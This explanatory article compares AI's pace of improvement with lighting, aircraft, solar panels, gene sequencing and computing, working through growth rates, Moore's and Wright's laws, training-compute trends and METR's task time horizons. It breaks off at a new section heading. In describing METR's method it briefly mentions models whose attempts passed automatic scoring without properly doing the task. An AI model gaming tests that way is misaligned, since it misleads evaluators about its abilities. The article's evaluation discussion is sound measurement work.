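# How AI's rate of improvement compares with past technologies

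## How rates of improvement are calculated

Researchers, company executives and journalists often say that artificial intelligence (AI) is improving faster than any earlier technology. They usually compare it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Some people who have studied the question agree that AI's pace is unprecedented. Others find it fast but within the range of earlier technologies, and some doubt that AI ability can be measured on any scale that would allow a rate to be calculated.

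People who say that AI outruns Moore's law are comparing the number of transistors per chip with some measure of AI, which may be the amount of computing used to build a system, the price of using it, or its score on a test. These measures can change at very different speeds, so a comparison needs to name the quantity on each side and express both growth rates in the same way.

### Figures of merit and growth rates

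A figure of merit is the quantity an analyst chooses to represent a technology's performance. For a lamp, it might be the lumen-hours of light that a dollar buys. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues point out that no single figure captures everything. A computer has speed, storage, size and cost, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it applies to almost anything people make, but they acknowledged that the unit itself can change. A transistor in a modern chip, for example, may perform quite differently from the separate transistors that came before it.

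Some measures of performance rise with scale alone. A power station twice the size produces twice the electricity with no advance in engineering. Intensive measures avoid this problem by dividing performance by cost, mass, volume or energy. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applies intensive measures to "technology domains", which are sets of artefacts that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Filament bulbs and light-emitting diodes would count as two domains because they produce light through different physics.

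Their formula for performance over time is exponential growth:

Q(t) = Q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀))

Here Q₀ is the performance in a starting year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this curve becomes a straight line with slope k. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses that slope as the yearly rate. Performance multiplies by exp(k) each year and doubles in a time T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. If the doubling time is known, the rate is k = 0.693 / T.

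| Growth per year | Yearly factor | Improvement rate k | Doubling time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2 years | 32 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.69 | 1 year | 1,024 |
| 300% | 4 | 1.39 | 6 months | about 1 million |
| 900% | 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 10 billion |

Some authors write k itself as a percentage, which differs from the annual percentage growth in performance. Basnet and Magee, for example, give a range of 3 to 65% a year for the domains that researchers had characterised by then. With k = 0.65, performance multiplies by 1.92 each year, which most readers would call growth of 92%. At 3% the two figures are nearly the same, so the confusion matters most for the fastest technologies, which would include AI if its progress can be measured this way.

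Percentages can also mislead when prices fall. When a price halves in a year, it falls by 50%, but the amount a dollar buys rises by 100%. Price falls of 90% and 99% sound similar, but a dollar buys ten times as much after the first and a hundred times as much after the second. The corresponding values of k are 2.3 and 4.6.

### Moore's law

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component. He explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more parts but also lowers the share of chips that work, so at any given time the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled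 each year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

The same article predicted that the cost of making a component would fall to a tenth of its level within five years. At that rate, the number of components per dollar would double every eighteen months (k = 0.46), compared with every year for the number of components per chip (k = 0.69). The second rate is 50% higher than the first, even though both describe the same technology, because they use different figures of merit.

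*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the growth in the number of components per chip into three factors. The count had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to the ingenuity of circuit and device designers, who had used less and less of the surface for isolation and wiring.

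When factors multiply, their improvement rates add. Over sixteen years, Moore's three factors improved at yearly rates of about 0.19 for area, 0.22 for finer lines and 0.29 for ingenuity. Allowing for rounding, these sum to 0.69, the rate of a yearly doubling. Moore thought ingenuity could contribute at most another factor of four. Without it, the other two rates sum to about 0.40, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore projected a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people now quote. Part of even that slower rate came from larger chips, so transistors per chip is not a strictly intensive measure.

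Stating Moore's law as a falling cost per transistor removes that difficulty. It also allows comparison with other technologies, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes. The name is now also used for any steady exponential improvement over time. Many products follow Moore's law in this loose sense. Nagy and colleagues include beer production and offshore gas pipelines, though these improve much more slowly than electronics. Exponential progress in AI would therefore not be unusual, and any claim that AI is exceptional has to rest on the size of its rate of improvement, k.

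### Wright's law

An older regularity ties cost to the amount produced and leaves the calendar out. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the cost of building an airframe fell as the number built went up. The general form, now called Wright's law, is

cost = c₀ · x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, meaning every unit made so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply cost declines. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−w). A typical learning rate is 20%, which corresponds to w = 0.32; McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, illustrate it by noting that the 200th item then costs 80% as much as the 100th. The word "learning" came from others. Wright offered three explanations for his results and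 took care not to call them a learning curve, according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*.

The two laws appear to disagree about what drives progress, yet in most data nobody can tell them apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = x₀ · exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = c₀ · x₀^(−w) · exp(−wgt)

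which is an exponential fall in cost over time, or Moore's law in its general form, with k = wg. Devendra Sahal, a scholar of technological change, pointed this out in 1979.

A hypothetical product with a 20% learning rate becomes 20% cheaper each time its cumulative output doubles. If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, cost falls by about 8% a year and takes a little over eight years to halve. If cumulative output doubles every year, cost falls by 20% a year and halves in about three years. To halve its cost every two years, the pace of Moore's law, the product would need cumulative output to almost triple each year. A high yearly rate of improvement can therefore come from rapid growth in cumulative output, even if the learning rate is ordinary.

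Nagy and colleagues tested Sahal's argument on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They measured w directly from cost and production, then also calculated it by dividing the rate at which cost fell by the rate at which production grew, and the two values agreed closely. They also found that the laws were almost equally accurate at forecasting, with Wright's slightly better.

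Wright's law and a simple time trend agree partly because cumulative production is a running total. One good or bad year barely changes it, so it grows smoothly even when yearly output varies widely. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that Wright's law could clearly outperform a simple time trend only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuated a great deal, which it seldom did in the paper's data on 51 products and technologies.

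### Whether experience causes the fall in cost

If producing more of a technology makes it cheaper, a government or an investor can speed up its improvement by buying more of it. Solar subsidies have often rested on this reasoning. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that using learning curves in economic models raises serious problems. One is that lower prices may increase production, because cheaper goods sell in larger numbers.

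*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) sets out Nordhaus's model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unconnected with production, such as better materials from another industry. Demand grows by 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Output then grows by about 15% a year. An analyst who plots the logarithm of cost against the logarithm of cumulative output will find a slope of minus one third, which means a learning rate of about 21%. This is very close to the textbook figure, even though none of the fall in cost came from experience in production.

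Adding a time trend to the statistical model can separate the effect of experience from that of time, but not when production grows smoothly and exponentially. Experience and time then rise together, which makes the estimates unstable. Data from the wartime economy of the United States help avoid this problem because battlefield needs largely set the demand for weapons, whatever they cost, and production surged and then dropped. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had fallen steeply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car declined throughout.

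Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime records and estimated how much of the fall in cost belonged to the passage of time:

- a third, in 152 series on the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles
- 60%, in the unit costs of 523 military products
- 54%, in price indices for War Department contracts

Experience accounts for most of the rest. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports that the two influences contributed in "roughly similar proportions".

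This is the best evidence available, though the three datasets are not equally strong. The labour results hold under most changes of method. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears once the analysis allows each branch of the War Department its own time trend. "Experience" here also includes anything that grows along with a product's output, such as research spending. Wartime factories mostly produced fixed designs in bulk, whereas chips and AI models improve through successive new designs, so an even split may not apply to them.

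Other findings favour the time trend. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee and co-authors in which performance improved exponentially even in domains where the number of patents, a rough gauge of inventive effort, did not grow exponentially. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved considerably before they reached commercial production, when there was hardly any production experience to learn from. Learning in the factory may still contribute, but these results make it hard to treat cumulative output as the whole cause of improvement.

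### The quantities that stand for progress in AI

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Analysts use several measures to track the inputs and results of training.

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. It is the most direct evidence of ability, but it is also the hardest to turn into a rate because it cannot pass 100%. If a model's score rises from 90% to 95% in a year, the score has grown by about 6%, which gives k = 0.05, but the number of errors has halved, which gives k = 0.69.

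Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that it has doubled. But it is an input, and it is not intensive, because it rises when a company buys more chips or runs them for longer, as well as when chips get better. Price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides, isolates the contribution of the chips.

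Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer who uses four times the computing and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The rates add, as with Moore's three factors, so 1.39 and 1.10 give a total of about 2.5. Part of that total reflects better technology, but part may reflect only a larger budget.

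Price per capability is what a customer pays for a fixed level of performance. One example is the price per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. This is the closest counterpart in AI to the cost of a transistor or the price of an hour of light, because it holds the service constant. The price also depends on sellers' profit margins, so a price war can be mistaken for a technical advance.

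## How fast lighting, aircraft, solar panels, gene sequencing and computers improved

People on every side of the argument about AI compare it with lighting, aircraft, solar panels, gene sequencing and computers, because each has either a long record or an unusually careful one. Where a record gives only a first and a last value, k is an average rate, calculated as the natural logarithm of the total gain, divided by the number of years between the two values. None of the five technologies improved at a constant rate throughout.

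### Lighting

In the mid-1990s the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of light since prehistoric times. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) uses the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more light than a traditional 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. Nobody had recorded the output of ancient lamps, so Nordhaus measured it. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kg of wood over three hours and measured the light with a light meter. He then did the same with a Roman lamp he had bought and filled with sesame oil. He combined the amount of light each fuel gave with an estimate of the work needed to obtain the fuel, which gave a price in hours of labour. For recent centuries he could use fuel prices and wages.

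By his estimate, reproduced in Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, people in the Old Stone Age worked about 58 hours for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, mostly gathering wood. The same light took a little over five hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent lamp. The amount of light an hour of work could buy therefore rose about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, which gives k = 0.056 and a doubling every 12 years. The inflation-adjusted price fell less, from about $4.30 to an eighth of a cent, or roughly 3,500-fold (k = 0.042). The price in working time fell faster because wages rose, which had little to do with lamps. The 1992 price covers only the electricity, and compact fluorescent lamps were expensive then, so the full cost of light fell somewhat less than these figures suggest.

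Lamps became about 900 times more efficient between 1800 and 1992, or 3.5% a year, according to figures from Nordhaus quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER). Much of this progress came in jumps, when a new kind of lamp replaced an old one. Electric filament bulbs improved from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to 14.2 in 1990, an average of only 1.6% a year, and most of that gain came before 1920. They had nearly stopped improving decades before the arrival of their replacement, the compact fluorescent lamp, which produced 68 lumens per watt in 1992.

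Official statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light because price indices tracked what people bought for lighting, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. When a household replaced its oil lamps with electric bulbs, the indices did not account for the extra light it got for its money. Nordhaus calculated that conventional methods had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. That is an error of 3.5 to 3.8% a year, nearly as large as the real rate of improvement.

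Improvement rates differ widely between lighting technologies. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that the performance of filament bulbs improves by about 4.5% a year, doubling every 15 years, and that of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) by about 36%, doubling every two years. The LED figure may be too high. Under Haitz's law, a lighting industry rule of thumb, the cost of LED light per lumen falls tenfold each decade, which gives k = 0.23. Energy efficiency has risen even more slowly. The best LED bulbs in shops in the early 2020s gave about 210 lumens per watt, three times as much as the fluorescent lamp of 1992, so k was about 0.04, close to the rate of the previous two centuries.

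### Aircraft

The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at an airspeed of about 48 km/h. The current speed record certified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale dates from July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached 3,530 km/h. Speed therefore rose about 74-fold in 73 years, an average rate of 0.059 per year, which is almost the same as the rate for the labour price of light.

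| Period | Record at the end of the period | Aircraft | Improvement rate k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903–1913 | 204 km/h | Deperdussin monoplane | 0.15 |
| 1913–1934 | 709 km/h | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 0.06 |
| 1934–1945 | 976 km/h | Gloster Meteor jet | 0.03 |
| 1945–1965 | 3,331 km/h | Lockheed YF-12 | 0.06 |
| 1965–1976 | 3,530 km/h | Lockheed SR-71 | 0.005 |
| 1976–2026 | 3,530 km/h | none faster | 0 |

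Aircraft speed rose fastest in the first decade, and its growth had slowed to a fifth of that rate by the Second World War, partly because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines removed that limit, and speed began to climb again at its interwar rate. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by more than a third in a single day. Beyond three times the speed of sound, friction with the air heats an aircraft so much that ordinary aluminium loses its strength, so the SR-71 needed a mostly titanium body. Few customers wanted to pay for that, and speed is only one of the things that make an aircraft useful.

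The date when aircraft stopped getting faster depends on what counts as an aircraft. The X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air. Including it would double the total gain in speed, raise the average rate of improvement to about 0.08, and make the end of progress nine years earlier.

### Solar panels

Solar panels, or modules, are usually compared by their price per watt of generating capacity. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* shows that this price fell from $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars. Capacity per dollar therefore grew 280-fold, doubling every 5.3 years (k = 0.13).

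Over the same period, the world's installed capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to 578,553 megawatts, or almost 21 doublings. *Solar pv prices vs cumulative capacity* gives a learning rate of 20.2%, very close to the typical figure under Wright's law. Using only the first and last years gives about 24%, so the result depends a little on the weight given to the end points. Either way, solar panel prices fell rapidly more because installed capacity grew by an average of about 40% a year for over four decades than because the learning rate was exceptional.

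The rate varied from year to year. Prices hardly moved for several years in the 2000s, when panel makers were short of purified silicon, and then fell by roughly three quarters between 2008 and 2012. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* continues the series to 2024 with benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. By the end of that year, mainstream modules there cost around 10 euro cents per watt at wholesale, which would raise the average rate since 1976 to about 0.15. Some of that drop came from a glut of Chinese panels. European prices rose in March 2026, though the trading platform sun.store told PV Tech, a trade publication, that the increase might be temporary.

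Electricity from solar panels has stopped getting cheaper for now. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024, and Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the same agency, put it at $44 in 2025. Panels are now so cheap that land, labour, grid connections and interest make up most of the cost, so further falls in panel prices reduce the total by less.

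### Gene sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked its laboratories' DNA sequencing costs from 2001 to 2022. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $562 in May 2022. The amount of sequencing a dollar buys therefore grew 170,000-fold, doubling every 14 months on average (k = 0.58).

Hardly any year resembled that average. Until October 2007 the cost fell at a rate of 0.43, a little faster than Moore's law. Over the next four years it fell from $7.1 million to $7,743, a rate of 1.7, so that a dollar bought twice as much sequencing every five months. In the first of those years alone, the cost fell 21-fold. From October 2011 to May 2022 the rate was only 0.25, slower than Moore's law. A large part of that progress came in one quarter of 2015, when new machines from Illumina helped cut the cost from $4,211 to $1,363.

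The break in 2007–08 came from a change of technology. Laboratories had been using the Sanger method, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 DNA letters. The machines that replaced it read much shorter pieces, mostly 75 to 150 letters, but read millions at once. Short pieces are harder to put in order, so laboratories have to read each part of the genome more times. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute assumed six readings of every position until 2007 and thirty from April 2008. The cost of raw sequence therefore fell faster than the cost of a genome. A million letters cost $397 in October 2007 and 9 cents four years later, a rate of 2.1.

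For much of the period, the institute calculated the cost of a human genome by taking the cost of sequencing a million letters of whatever DNA its laboratories were working on, including that of chickens and sea urchins, and scaling it up to three billion letters. Human DNA did not make up most of the output until 2009. The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and a share of the machines' purchase price, but leave out assembling and interpreting the sequence. Real projects could cost much more. The dog genome, published in 2005, is about the same size as the human one and cost around $30 million. The calculated cost of a genome in October of that year was $13.8 million.

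Wetterstrand and LoTempio think a single curve is unlikely to replace this one, because machines now differ in how long a stretch of DNA they read at once and how accurately they read it. Manufacturers' prices are the main guide to what has happened since. Illumina (2025) put the price of a genome at about $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in August 2025. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026) reports that a rival, Element Biosciences, announced a $100 genome in February 2026. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced one for $60 that October. The fall from $1,000 to $60 in eleven years gives k = 0.26, almost exactly the rate in the institute's figures after 2011.

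A manufacturer's headline price is usually based on a machine running at full capacity and leaves out much of the cost of running a laboratory. The Sanger Institute in Britain was paying around $500 per genome in early 2024, the same as in 2022 (*Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate*, 2024). Human Longevity (2026) began selling genomes to the public for $599 in August 2026, ten times Ultima's figure, though for a clinical-grade service.

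### Computing

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) asked much the same question about computing as he had about light. He measured computing speed relative to a person working by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He collected data on 253 devices and calculated how much a fixed amount of computation cost on each, including the purchase price and running costs.

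No single test suits both a Victorian adding machine and a modern computer. Nordhaus compared early devices by how fast they added, computers of the 1940s to 1970s by formulas that also included memory and multiplication, and later computers by benchmark programs. Errors could have built up over 150 years as he linked these different tests. To check, he had a recent personal computer do simple additions and multiplications, and it was 470 billion times faster than a person. The linked index had put the same machine at 410 billion times faster, a small difference on that scale.

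Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion, an average rate of 0.19 a year. Almost all of that fall came after 1944, the year Nordhaus identified as the break using a statistical test. Calculators had improved so little before then that in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. The rate was 0.37 from 1945 to 1980 and 0.64 from 1980 to 2006. Progress was slower for part of the electronic era, with a rate of 0.22 in the decade after 1975, before the rate rose to 0.74 in the following decade.

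Official statistics understated progress in computers too, though by far less than for light. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year relative to other prices from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus found a fall of 57.5% a year for computing power from 1990 to 2002. Part of the difference is that computers contain parts, such as the case and disc drive, that do not get cheaper as quickly as the processor. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. Nordhaus's figures may also understate progress, because they do not count tasks that earlier machines could not do at all.

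The cost of computation has kept falling since his series ended. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and for cloud computing, in which customers rent time on someone else's machines. They found that the cost kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since.

Transistor counts have grown more steadily. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 had 208 billion. That is a continuous growth rate of 0.35 per year over 53 years, or a doubling every two years, as Moore projected in 1975. Blackwell consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, but counting only one lengthens the doubling time by just a month. Computing power per dollar grew much faster in the 1980s and 1990s because transistors were also switching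 faster, which transistor counts don't measure.

Energy per computation is a third measure. Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, and his colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years since 1946 (k = 0.44), about a trillion-fold in all. Koomey later found that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to a little over two and a half years (k ≈ 0.26). At that rate efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 80-fold at the earlier rate. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage each time they made it smaller, so a chip with more transistors used hardly any more power. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current at lower voltages, and that saving largely ended.

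### The five records in the same units

The prices of light, solar panels and computing are adjusted for inflation, but the sequencing costs are not. Adjusting them would add about 0.02 to each rate.

| Figure of merit | Period | Total gain | Average k | Doubling time | How the rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light per hour of work | 1800–1992 | 45,000 | 0.056 | 12 years | Jumps with each new kind of lamp |
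| Light per dollar | 1800–1992 | 3,500 | 0.042 | 16 years | As above |
| Aircraft speed record | 1903–1976 | 74 | 0.059 | 12 years | 0.15 in the first decade; zero since 1976 |
| Solar capacity per dollar | 1976–2019 | 280 | 0.13 | 5.3 years | Stalled in the 2000s, then fell sharply |
| Genomes per dollar | 2001–2022 | 170,000 | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.43 to 2007, 1.7 to 2011, then 0.25 |
| Computations per dollar | 1850–2006 | 7 trillion | 0.19 | 3.6 years | Near zero to 1944, 0.37 to 1980, then 0.64; slower since the mid-2010s |
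| Transistors per chip | 1971–2024 | 90 million | 0.35 | 2 years | Fairly steady |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1 trillion | 0.44 | 1.6 years | About 0.26 after 2000 |

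## The view that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology

Gene sequencing had the fastest long-run average of the five technologies, with an improvement rate of 0.58. People who think AI has no precedent point to training compute and the time horizon, both of which have grown at least twice as fast. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person.

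### Training compute

In 2018 OpenAI analysed the largest AI training runs since 2012 and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months (k = 2.4), or grown more than elevenfold a year. The total increase was over 300,000-fold, whereas Moore's law would have given about sevenfold. This comparison became a standard way of showing how fast AI was advancing.

Growth has been slower since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the computing behind them, later put it at four to five times a year (k = 1.4 to 1.6), a doubling every five to six months. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown at a similar pace, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (k = 1.2), according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

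Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) attributes a significant part of the improvement in AI performance to growth in training compute. GPT-2, from 2019, could produce only rudimentary text, while GPT-4, from 2023, was trained with vastly more compute and could solve sophisticated problems. Epoch judged that by 2030 developers could probably do a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which might bring an advance as drastic as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

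The same work compares AI with three earlier technologies during their years of fastest growth, using the lower figure of fourfold growth per year for AI.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training compute | Recent years | 4 | 1.39 | 6 months |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2 | 0.69 | 12 months |
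| Solar capacity installation | 2001–2010 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 21 months |

AI has grown fastest in Epoch's comparison, but its doubling time is only a month shorter than genome sequencing's, and recorded data-centre capacity has grown no faster than sequencing did. Epoch describes AI as outpacing "some of the fastest technological expansions in recent history", so a technology outside the three it chose could have grown faster.

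The comparison is fair in that all four rows measure how much of something people bought or did, but none measures how good the technology was. Solar capacity grew by about 50% a year in the 2000s, yet for several of those years panels hardly got cheaper. Developers have also lengthened notable training runs by about 20% a year since 2010 and bought many more chips, so a large part of the growth in training compute reflects spending rather than better technology.

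### How METR measures the time horizon

The second quantity is an attempt to measure what the models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025). Models at that time almost always succeeded at tasks that took a person less than four minutes, but seldom succeeded at tasks that took more than about four hours. They seemed to have most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps, but to fail at stringing many steps together. How long a task took a person was therefore a good guide to whether a model could do it.

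METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time the task took during quality checks.

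Each model then attempts every task six times, working as an agent, which means that software lets it run programs and act over many steps. A program scores the results automatically. Reviewers look for attempts that passed the scoring test without doing the task properly, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. It can be written as

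P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly one half, which is why METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and β is 1. The curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a steeper curve would have a smaller gap between the two.

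The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

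### How quickly the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019, and the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year (k = 1.19) and by more than a thousand in six years.

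METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity, but exponential growth fitted the data much better than either. METR saw no reason to fit a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. It is also very hard to predict where such a curve would level off using only data from its early part.

The tests soon started to become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026 METR replaced them with a larger collection, Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks and left out some flawed ones. On the new collection, the time horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024. This result made it harder to dismiss the faster pace as an accident of a few data points, as one could have with the first paper.

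By May 2026 the larger collection was also running short of difficult tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Locating the 50% point on the curve requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the strongest models were failing too few. The journalist Timothy Lee had written in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), that the chart might soon be obsolete.

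In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The horizon had been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year (k = 2.3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information.

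This was well above the original trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes in late 2025, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 16 hours a year later, compared with the roughly 40 hours of a working week. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different collections of tasks, but the gap is large.

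The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. When a contributor to the online forum LessWrong repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a failure suggests that the task is longer than the successful attempts alone would indicate. If the timings had a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

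A constant error in METR's human times would not change the doubling time. If METR overstated every human time by a factor of two, it would also overstate every model's horizon by a factor of two, and the growth from one model to the next would look the same. An error that grew with the length of the task could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

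### What "faster than any technology" asserts

The claim can mean that no earlier technology expanded as quickly as AI training has. The evidence for this version is growth in training compute, which measures effort. Epoch's comparison supports the claim for the three technologies it includes.

The claim can also mean that AI's abilities have grown faster than the performance of any earlier technology. Training compute can't establish this, because nobody knows in advance how much ability a given amount of computing will produce. The time horizon is much better evidence, since it is based on which tasks the models completed. But it covers a narrow range of work, and people also dispute whether doubling it amounts to doubling ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to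 five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

If the horizon is accepted as a figure of merit, whether AI is improving faster than any earlier technology depends on the period chosen. The rate in METR's first paper, 1.19, is about twice the long-run average for gene sequencing but lower than the 1.7 that sequencing kept up for four years after October 2007. The rate in the November 2026 update, 2.3, is higher than 1.7 but lower than the 3.0 of sequencing's best single year, when the cost of a genome fell 21-fold. The case that AI is unprecedented therefore rests mainly on the growth of the horizon since 2024, and it would be much stronger if the current pace continued for several more years.

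The sequencing rate is also for genomes per dollar, whereas METR doesn't hold the cost of a model constant and checks that each model had enough computing to work with during the test. A longer time horizon can therefore come from better methods, a more expensive training run, or letting the model do more work on each task. Because the time horizon measures capability without adjusting for cost or computing, part of its growth reflects the same increase in effort that training compute measures.

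Press reports often drop these distinctions. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says METR found that AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months. METR's much narrower finding was that the length of software tasks a model could complete half the time had doubled at that rate.

### Time horizons and real work

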